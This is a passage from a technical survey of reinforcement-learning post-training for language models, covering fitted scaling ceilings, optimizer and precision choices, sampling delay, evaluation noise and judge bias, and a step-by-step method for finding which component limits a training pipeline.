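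The first recipe appears to level off long before it does. At 3 times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, another 10% of compute adds only 0.35 points, which a team could easily miss in the noise. The team might mistake 65 for the ceiling when a quarter of the total gain is still to come. The slower recipe is behind until 7 times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, so a team that ran only a short comparison would reject the recipe that ends up 10 points higher.

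### Which settings moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one setting at a time on a baseline similar to GRPO, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

In the first set of experiments, the loss function and numerical precision had the clearest effects on the ceiling. The baseline used the clipping rule from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. Two alternatives, GSPO and CISPO, reached much higher ceilings. GSPO compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens, and CISPO limits a token's weight in the update without dropping the token. Precision matters because one program samples the responses and another trains on them, and rounding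 makes the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The optimizer weights tokens by the ratio of these probabilities, so the rounding errors distort the update.

The next table gives the fitted curves for ScaleRL and several variants. The variants with 8 and 32 samples per prompt keep the total batch size the same by changing the number of prompts.

| Run | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling |
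|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| 8 samples per prompt instead of 16 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 58.5% |
| 32 samples per prompt | 2,936 | 2.07 | 59.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Larger batches and longer responses each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made half of its eventual gain after 2,542 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made only about 8%. The number of samples per prompt made little difference. More samples did help in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but the batch size increased with the number of samples.

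Other choices mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalize long responses or cut them off. The evidence is less consistent for sampling delay and the choice of prompts. The abstract lists both among the choices that hardly move the ceiling, but according to an appendix, the method of handling delayed samples does move it. In one experiment, permanently dropping prompts that the policy solved at least 90% of the time also moved the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues treat differences within 2 points as noise because the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points when they repeated one recipe three times.

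Undoing one choice at a time in the finished recipe left every ceiling within that margin. Higher precision therefore raised the ceiling by 9 points on the baseline but by at most about 2 in ScaleRL, a cross-difference of −7 or lower. In this pipeline, the precision fix and the rest of the recipe are substitutes, probably because the other choices already make training less sensitive to rounding errors. On the larger Scout model, the fix still helped within the full recipe.

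Some of the 9 points may also be extrapolation error. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the standard fits leave out the first 1,500, so its estimated ceiling is based on a short stretch of training. The 16,000-GPU-hour runs give better estimates because by then ScaleRL had reached about 97% of its projected gain.

### Estimating the ceiling of an unfinished run

In their 2026 chess study, Shen and colleagues object that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to level off. Most of their runs were too short for this, and only the 20M model's runs determined the full curve. For the rest, they used a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates the middle of the S-curve and has no ceiling.

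The first recipe in the example shows why this is a problem. A curve with a ceiling of 80, $B = 0.85$ and a $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ 2.26 times as large stays within 0.2 points of the first recipe's curve up to the first recipe's $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, so no realistic evaluation could distinguish the two using only the early part of the run. At 9 times that compute, the first recipe's curve reaches 68 and the other reaches 73.

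Khatri and colleagues predicted their runs well, but they had already seen most of the gain in each one. They fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000, and by the halfway point ScaleRL had made about 90% of its gain. In the 100,000-hour run, they used the first 93% of the gain to predict the next 5%. Such forecasts can help a team decide whether to extend a long run, but they don't show that a short run is enough to estimate the ceiling.

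The estimate also depends on the type of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it projected a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out more of the early training changed that to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, close to where the run levelled off. But the quality of the fit doesn't always show which curve is right. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies learning from real-world environments, several S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, and the paper chose between them using a theory of how learning proceeds. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived both the S-curve and the straight line as approximations. Their forecasts of later training were more reliable for some training mixtures and test domains than for others.

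### Two other accounts of saturation

Tan and colleagues found that returns diminish with model size, but their formula has no ceiling for compute. If $L$ is the share of held-out math problems that a model gets wrong, $N$ its number of parameters and $X$ either compute or data, their law is

$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

$E(N)$ sets the starting level for each model size. If $k$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the remaining errors. $k$ rises with model size toward a limit of $K_{\max}$, and the increase was already slowing beyond 32B. At small compute budgets, a 32B model outperformed a 72B one because it could train for more steps.

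The law fitted both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models closely, with $R^2$ above 0.99. Taken literally, it predicts that enough training will remove every error, but Tan and colleagues describe learning efficiency as nearly constant during rapid improvement, when laws with and without a ceiling are hardest to tell apart. Overfitting to repeated problems probably doesn't explain why Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-hour runs levelled off, because those runs made only about ten passes through their problems, and 25 passes did no harm in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

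Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive the shape of the training curve from the optimizer's settings. They assume that the policy's average reward is enough to describe its progress, and treat that reward like a weight on a spring with friction, settling toward a plateau $R_\infty$. In the case they fit to their data, the reward after $t$ steps is

$$R(t)=R_\infty-(R_\infty-R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t},$$

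where $\omega$ sets the speed. This curve levels off much sooner than the S-curve. The table shows how many times as much training each needs to go from half of the total gain to 90% and 99% of it, if every step takes the same compute.

| Curve | To 90% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, $B=1$ | 9.0 | 99 |
| S-curve, $B=1.92$ (ScaleRL) | 3.1 | 11 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 2.3 | 4.0 |

If Ghosh and colleagues are right, a run that looks flat is probably close to its limit. Their formula fitted the training rewards of three models, with 1.5B to 7B parameters, with $R^2$ of at least 0.91. But the runs lasted only two passes over a set of grade-school math problems, which is too short to tell whether slow gains would have continued. As the theory predicts, using 16 samples per prompt instead of 4 made the curves less noisy but didn't change the plateau much.

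A flat reward curve can also mean that the training signal has disappeared. For the 7B model, Ghosh and colleagues recorded a growing share of prompts whose responses all earned the same reward. GRPO learns nothing from these prompts, so the reward would stop rising even if the policy could still improve.

### Do these results carry over to preference rewards?

All the studies of training curves above use rewards from automatic checks, but some of their findings should carry over to preference training. Rounding errors and delayed samples distort token probabilities whatever the source of the reward, and averaging over a larger batch reduces noise with a reward model too.

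The ceiling is harder to apply to a learned reward, because an S-curve never falls. The proxy reward might follow an S-curve while the gold reward rises, peaks and declines. More efficient settings would then bring the policy to the peak, and past it, sooner. A team that doubled its training speed and kept the same number of steps could end up with a worse model and wrongly blame the faster settings.

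Khatri and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so their results don't show the effect of the penalty, which preference training relies on to limit overoptimization. Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests that the penalty matters even when the reward is exact. In their model, a policy first chooses a strategy for solving a problem and then carries it out. Suppose it chooses three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and only the first and third work. With a very small KL penalty, training removes the second and keeps the ratio between the other two, so the policy chooses them 86% and 14% of the time. With no penalty, the policy ends up using only the first and loses the third, which other problems might need.

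### Sampling delay and offline training

Generating responses takes much of the time in RL, so many teams let the policy keep sampling while training continues. The optimizer therefore uses responses from a slightly older policy. In Khatri and colleagues' math runs, delays of up to 4 and up to 8 updates worked equally well, provided the sampling program received new weights as soon as they were ready, even halfway through a response.

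Preference training may tolerate less delay. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu et al., 2025) reports that a delay of 5 steps in PPO-based RLHF slowed learning and lowered final quality. Its method avoids most of the delay by scoring responses while the policy is still writing them, and by carrying only a few unfinished responses over to the next step. On StackExchange questions, a 7B policy reached the same proxy reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300, though people might not have rated the two policies equally. The two studies also used different optimizers, so the type of reward may not explain why the delay was harmful.

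Ghosh and colleagues' theory relates the safe delay to the learning rate. Training becomes unstable when

$$K\,\eta\,D > 1-\mu,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $D$ the delay in updates, $\mu$ the share of the last update that carries over into the next, and $K$ the strength of the pull toward the plateau. With $K = 0.12$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.8$, the limit is about 5.6 updates, and doubling the learning rate halves it. A team that shortens the delay may therefore be able to raise the learning rate too. Ghosh and colleagues tested this limit only on a toy policy with eight possible responses. It roughly marked the point where the reward began to oscillate, but the reward never diverged.

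Offline training, such as DPO on fixed pairs, is the extreme case of delay, since the policy learns only from responses collected beforehand. Comparisons with online methods often change where the responses come from, whether anything scores new ones, and the loss function, all at once. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPO changed all three. DPO's loss function is probably not its main weakness, since online DPO did well in Spangher and colleagues' experiments.

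Asghari and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of where the responses come from. They found that comparisons of responses from the current policy worked much better than the same number from the starting policy. Either better coverage or a reward model that stays accurate for longer could explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two because it updated the reward model and the policy together.

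Cheng and colleagues recently studied another kind of offline training, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on math, either this way or with GRPO. Imitation generally damaged skills outside math more than GRPO did, especially in Gemma, although the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the GRPO versions on hard science questions. In their theory, the damage comes from the choice of demonstrations. In the example with three strategies, GRPO keeps the first and third, which both work, but a policy that sees demonstrations of only the third abandons the first. The imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the GRPO runs, which could by itself have caused some of the forgetting.

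### When a component gain is a tuning gain

The same problem affects many comparisons of components. Khatri and colleagues got poor results from GSPO with the clipping threshold in its original paper, and they had to raise the threshold about tenfold before the method worked well. A study that used the published value would have ranked GSPO too low. DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell as they raised its upper clipping threshold, while CISPO hardly changed over the range they tried. A comparison of these two losses at one threshold therefore depends on how well that threshold suits DAPO.

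Published methods also tend to combine several changes. Li and colleagues point out in their primer on reasoning data that DAPO changes both the loss and the selection of prompts, so we can't tell from its results which change helped. They add that a higher score may come from a higher performance ceiling, faster training or a different way of measuring.

Tuning can produce an apparent gain even when it doesn't improve the model. Suppose a team tries eight settings for its new component and compares the best result with one run of the old component. If neither the new component nor the settings make a difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.35 points (the rough estimate for Ivison and colleagues' pipeline), the new component will appear to win by 0.5 points on average. PPO's average advantage over DPO in their study was 0.7 points.

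A better component may need different optimizer settings, so comparing two components under identical settings can also be unfair. Ivison and colleagues' 70B reward models allowed a weaker KL penalty, and holding the penalty fixed would have hidden part of their value. Suppose a component has quality $r$, the optimizer has a setting $s$, and the final score is $60 + r - (s-r)^2$. A team starts with $r = 0$ and its best setting, $s = 0$. Raising $r$ to 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score without retuning and 0.10 with it. Raising $r$ to 1 adds nothing without retuning and 1 point with it. A team can keep well-tuned settings after a small upgrade, but if it doesn't retune after a large one, it may wrongly conclude that the component was never the bottleneck.

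## How can the limiting component be found in a given pipeline?

When a pipeline's score stops rising, a team can narrow down the cause in six steps. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but none of the studies described so far tests whether all six together find the limiting component.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the plateau is real | Tested, one check at a time |
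| 2. Compare best-of-N selection with the trained policy | Studies have measured the numbers, but reading them as a diagnosis is inference |
| 3. Compare gains on training, held-out and target prompts | Mostly inference |
| 4. Swap one component | Tested in many ablation studies |
| 5. Improve two components in a two-by-two design | Standard statistics, but published examples are mostly too noisy |
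| 6. Divide gains by costs, fix one component and start again | Inference from economic theory |

Steps 2 and 3 need no new training runs, so a team can finish them before it pays for a new component.

### Is the plateau real?

Suppose a policy answers 60% of 500 test questions correctly. The standard error of that score is $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4/500}$, or about 2.2 points. If the team compares two such policies without pairing their answers to each question, their scores must differ by about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level, so a real gain of 3 points would usually look like a plateau.

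The team can detect much smaller differences with the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling a model's answers and noise from the choice of questions. Pairing, which means comparing two models question by question, removes much of the question noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the answer noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points to be told apart without either technique, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang also compared two training runs on 500 software tasks. Pairing gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. These results all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the improvement may be different for win rates.

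Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In a project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores from one fine-tuning recipe repeated with new random seeds varied by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents post-trained a 4B model, the standard deviation over three seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on code. Small tests increase the measured variation. *SD-Search* (2026) reports standard deviations over five seeds of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125.

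A team therefore needs to run its own baseline several times before it can interpret any change. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 times the estimate from three runs, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five. If the standard deviation is 5 points and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level, the usual formula for comparing two averages gives 16 runs of each version for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. The number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 1 point, about four runs per version would be enough for the 2-point gain.

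Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish a plateau. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with a null test, which compares a model with itself, and with equivalence tests. In an equivalence test, a team decides beforehand what size of gain is too small to matter, say 1 point. If an upgrade then adds 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.4, the 90% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.0, and the team can conclude that any gain is too small to matter. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from −2.2 to 2.8, so the upgrade may have produced a meaningful gain.

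### Judges, benchmarks and averages

A language-model judge adds its own errors. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final estimate, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In the safety test and a test of political ideology, correct standard errors were two to three times as large as the usual ones. Adding items doesn't reduce the error from picking a strict or lenient judge. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

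Part of this error cancels when the same judge compares two policies, since a strict judge is strict with both, but a bias toward one of them doesn't cancel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that in 2023 researchers reported biases toward long answers, toward answers in a certain position and toward a judge's own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges followed detailed rubrics, and on two of its benchmarks the bias grew with answer length.

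The evidence that LLM judges favour their own output is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The judges didn't favour their own selections when the source was hidden, but they raised the scores of anything labelled as theirs. The bias in ordinary text may therefore come largely from style. A style bias is still a problem for preference training, because a policy can learn the judge's style from a reward model trained on that judge's labels. Ivison and colleagues trained their reward models largely on GPT-4's preferences and used GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate there was highest with the weakest KL penalty they plotted, while accuracy on GSM8K fell.

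A team can check for these biases by scoring a sample of responses with judges from other model families and by looking separately at pairs of similar length. If the gain disappears in either check, the team should have people rate some of the responses before changing the pipeline.

The benchmark may also have stopped distinguishing good models from better ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It classifies 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Newer benchmarks are only somewhat less likely to be saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a rate of 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

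These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measure uncertainty. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. If the top five models score between 90% and 91% on 10,000 questions, their index is 0.94 (very high saturation), but with the actual number of questions it would be 0.003 (very low). Their index also covers only the leading models, and a benchmark that no longer separates those may still measure differences between versions of an 8B policy. Running a much stronger model on the same questions is a more direct check. If it scores far above the team's plateau, the benchmark still has room to measure improvement.

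Finally, a flat average can hide a gain in one skill and a loss in another, so a team that watches only the average could mistake this trade for a plateau. Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, peaked after half a pass. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, hardly changed.

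### Three numbers on the same prompts

If the plateau is real, the next step is to find where the possible improvement is lost. The team takes about 500 prompts not used in training and samples 16 responses to each from the starting policy. The gold judge (whatever supplies the gold reward) picks the best of the 16, and the reward model separately picks the one it scores highest. The trained policy generates one response to each prompt. The gold judge then scores both sets of picks, the trained policy's responses and, as a baseline, single responses from the starting policy.

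The table gives three invented results, in percent, for a starting policy that scores 50.

| Best of 16, chosen by the gold judge | Best of 16, chosen by the reward model | Trained policy | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 58 | 57 | Reward model |
| 60 | 58 | 57 | Starting policy |
| 74 | 70 | 57 | Optimizer |

In the first row, the starting policy writes responses that would add 24 points, but the reward model finds only 8 of them. Training captures 7 of those 8, so a better optimizer could recover little more. In the second row, even perfect selection adds only 10 points. The reward model finds most of them, and a better one could add 2 more at this sample size. In the third row, the reward model finds 20 of the 24 points, but training keeps only 7.

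The second row needs a further check, because 16 samples may be too few. If the score of the gold judge's choice rises from 60 with 16 responses to 75 with 256, the policy can write good responses but rarely does, and more samples per prompt or a few demonstrations might be enough. If it stays at 60, the team probably needs a stronger policy. A judge that can't tell good responses from mediocre ones would produce the same row, so it is worth confirming that the judge scores a much stronger model's responses higher.

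No study described so far has used these three numbers to choose a component and then confirmed that the choice was right. Wen et al. came closest in their experiment with ten reward models, where they took the necessary measurements but used them to study accuracy. Hou et al. and Ivison et al. both compared the second number with the third and found smaller gains from training than from selection.

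Results from Ivison and colleagues show why the third row is only a starting point. Their policy began at 46.0% on GSM8K. With the larger UltraFeedback reward model, best-of-16 selection reached 67.0% and PPO reached 58.0%. Changing only the training prompts, to ones from GSM8K itself, raised the best PPO result to 62%, so the prompts accounted for nearly half of a gap that seemed to come from the optimizer. On AlpacaEval 2, the same policy began at 5.0%, and PPO reached 26.7% while selection reached 22.4%. The trained policy can beat best-of-16 because it can move further from its starting point.

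*RewardBench 2* provides another counterexample. Its three reward models from a different branch of the family match the third row, but the same optimizer worked well with other reward models, so the reward models caused the problem. Low reward variance can also produce this pattern. The third row therefore means that the loss happens during training. The optimizer is the easiest to check first, but the prompts or the reward model could also be the cause.

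### Matching the KL divergence

A team can compare selection with training only if it knows how far each has moved from the starting policy. Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8 nats, from that policy, while a trained policy could be 0.5 or 50 nats away.

Suppose the policy in the third row is at 0.5 nats. The optimizer has barely changed it, and a weaker KL penalty, a higher learning rate or a longer run may be enough. If the policy is at 50 nats, the team can also score the checkpoint closest to 1.8 nats. If that early checkpoint scores 66 and the final one 57, the run went past its peak. Stopping earlier would recover the lost 9 points, but gaining from further training would require a reward model that stays accurate on the newer responses. If the early checkpoint also scores about 57, the optimizer settings or the prompts are more likely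 the cause.

Even at the same KL divergence, training will usually do a little worse than best-of-N. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

The team can also match a longer run by sampling more responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) selected from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 5 nats. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave them the lowest. The team should therefore not use the reward model's scores for any of the three numbers.

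### How a wrong judge misleads the test

If the same judge both picks the best of 16 responses and scores it, the first number will be inflated. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of bad responses. If all 16 responses to a prompt are bad, the chance that it approves at least one is $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%. Across many such prompts, the first number could reach 74 when the responses are no better than 60, and the team would replace a reward model that was working. Multiple-choice questions also inflate the first number, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. Ivison and colleagues left such questions out of their best-of-N tests.

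A judge that shares the reward model's mistakes causes the opposite error. If the reward model learned from that judge's labels, the two will often choose the same bad responses. The judge might then score the reward model's choices at 70 when people would score them at 58, and the team would start tuning an optimizer that already works.

Using one judge to choose the responses and an unrelated judge to score them reduces both errors. People can also rate a sample of responses from each of the three sets. With 200 responses per set, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 58% from 74%.

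### Testing the prompts

The three numbers can't distinguish a prompt problem from an optimizer problem, so the team also compares the starting and trained policies on three sets of prompts. The first is a sample of the training prompts, the second comes from the same source but was left out of training, and the third represents the finished model's intended use. The gold judge scores both policies' responses on all three sets.

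If the gains are 9, 8 and 1 points, the policy has learned from the training prompts, but those prompts don't cover the target tasks. Gains of 9, 2 and 1 suggest that the policy has seen too few prompts too many times. Such a gap is unusual in short runs. Shang and colleagues found that after two passes, gold reward had increased by almost the same amount on test prompts as on training prompts. If the gains are small on all three sets, many prompts may carry no signal, or another component may be the cause.

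The prompts used to train the reward model should be separate as well. *OR Else* (2026), which compares optimizers, took its reward-model data and its policy prompts from the same dataset. It warns that overlap may have inflated the reward scores, possibly by different amounts for different methods.

The GSM8K result above is the best published example of running this test and then applying a fix, but it covers only one skill, and the gain depended on the reward model.

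### Swapping one component, then two

The measurements so far only suggest a cause. To confirm it, the team replaces the suspected component and trains again. The replacement should be clearly better, because a small upgrade that changes nothing is hard to interpret. A new reward model should share the policy's lineage, and the team should retune the KL coefficient for it. When the gold reward is a model, the team can also train directly on it. If that run stalls at the same score, the reward model wasn't the limit.

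A team can use a faster configuration to make time for repeated runs. Ivison and colleagues cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses in larger batches, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Five fast runs take as long as one standard run and show how much the results vary. The team should still confirm its final choice with the standard settings.

Suppose the tests point to both the reward model and the prompts. The team trains all four combinations, four times each, and gets these average scores.

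| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| New reward model | 60.5 | 65.0 |

Both upgrades together add 8.0 points, and separately they add 3.5 and 1.0, so the cross-difference is 3.5. If single runs have a standard deviation $s$ and there are $n$ runs of each combination, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $n = 4$, the standard error is 1.0 and the 95% interval is about 1.5 to 5.5, so the two components are complements in this pipeline. With one run of each, the interval would be −0.4 to 7.4, so the team couldn't rule out that the gains merely add.

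This error covers the training runs but not the choice of test questions. For that, the team can extend Wang's pairing to four models. It calculates the cross-difference separately for each question, then divides the standard deviation of those values by the square root of the number of questions. If the answer is also 1.0, the combined standard error is about 1.4 and the interval widens to 0.7 to 6.3. (This is slightly too cautious, because both errors include some of the same noise from sampled answers.)

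A team that suspects the reward model and the starting policy can first try the two-by-two design with best-of-16 selection, which needs no policy training. This shows whether a better reward model picks better responses from a better policy. The test can miss problems that appear only in training, such as the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*.

### Gain per unit of cost

Suppose the new reward model costs \$20,000 and the new prompts cost \$10,000. On the old pipeline, the reward model adds 1.75 points per \$10,000 and the prompts add 1.0, so the reward model is the better purchase. Once the team has the new reward model, the same prompts add 4.5 points. A team that ranked its options only once and rejected the prompts would miss what is now the best purchase. The team should therefore repeat the measurements after each fix, starting with the three numbers, because a better reward model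 changes the second and third.

Accounting for compute can also reverse a ranking based on scores alone. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B policy with DPO in 9 hours, which raised the starting policy's average by 4.2 points. PPO raised it by 5.4 points but took about three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model. If the runs used the same amount of hardware, DPO added about 4.7 points per 10 hours, while PPO's additional 1.2 points took about 73 more hours, or 0.16 points per 10 hours. PPO can still be the right choice for a team that needs those points and can't get them with less compute elsewhere.

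The ratio is unreliable when the gain is small and uncertain. An upgrade with a measured gain of 0.4 points for \$1,000 may have a good ratio, but if the standard error is 0.7 points, it may have added nothing. The team should also count costs that continue after training, such as generating 16 responses per query for best-of-16 sampling.

### From symptom to remedy

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, recommends starting from a symptom and making one quick check before changing anything. Several of these checks are for measurement faults. When a result won't reproduce, for example, Verma suggests first inspecting the sample size, the sampling settings and the program that extracts answers. In one of Verma's projects, the ranking from a 36-question test changed when the test grew to 500 questions. A score of 50% on 36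 questions has a standard error of 8 points, so the change is unsurprising.

The table applies the same approach to preference training. The likely causes are inferences from the studies in earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes are no larger than those between repeated runs | Noise | Paired comparison with more seeds | Larger tests, averaged answers |
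| One judge reports gains and others don't | Judge bias | Human ratings, pairs of similar length | Judges from other families |
| Gold judge finds good responses and the reward model doesn't | Weak reward model | Swap the reward model | Labels on the policy's own responses |
| Gold judge finds few good responses, even among 256 | Weak starting policy | Swap the policy | Demonstrations, more pretraining or a larger model |
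| Selection works, training doesn't, and KL is low | Too little optimization | Longer run or weaker KL penalty | Retune the optimizer |
| Selection works, training doesn't, and an earlier checkpoint was better | Overoptimization | Reward accuracy on the latest responses | Stop earlier, retrain the reward model |
| Selection works but the proxy reward barely rises | Low reward variance or prompts without a signal | Spread of scores within each prompt | Another reward model, filtered prompts |
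| Gains on held-out prompts but not on target prompts | Wrong mix of prompts | Train on target prompts | Add prompts for the missing tasks |
| An upgrade helps only after another upgrade | Complements | Two-by-two design | Buy both |

Two symptoms can occur together, and a pipeline near its limit in every component may show none of them clearly.

### When a small diagnosis doesn't transfer

Teams often run these tests on a small model because each run takes less compute, but the limiting component can change with size. A larger policy usually writes good responses more often, so the bottleneck may move from the policy to the reward model as the policy grows. Larger policies also gained less from training in Hou and colleagues' experiments, so an upgrade worth 1 point at 9B could be worth much less at 200B. In Li's experiments, a method that did far worse than DPO at 1.5B outperformed it at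 7B.

Short runs are risky for similar reasons. A reward model's errors may do no harm until the policy has moved far enough to exploit them, and a slow optimizer recipe can overtake a fast one late in training. A diagnosis from small runs is more trustworthy if the same component limits the result at two or three sizes and the small runs reach the KL divergence planned for the large run.

A team can measure the first two of the three numbers on its full-size starting policy and reward model, and use small models only for the tests that require training. Sampling sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts gives 8,000 responses, about an eighth of what Ivison and colleagues sampled in a single PPO run. Sampling took more than 95% of their training time, so these measurements need only a fraction of the compute of one full-size run.
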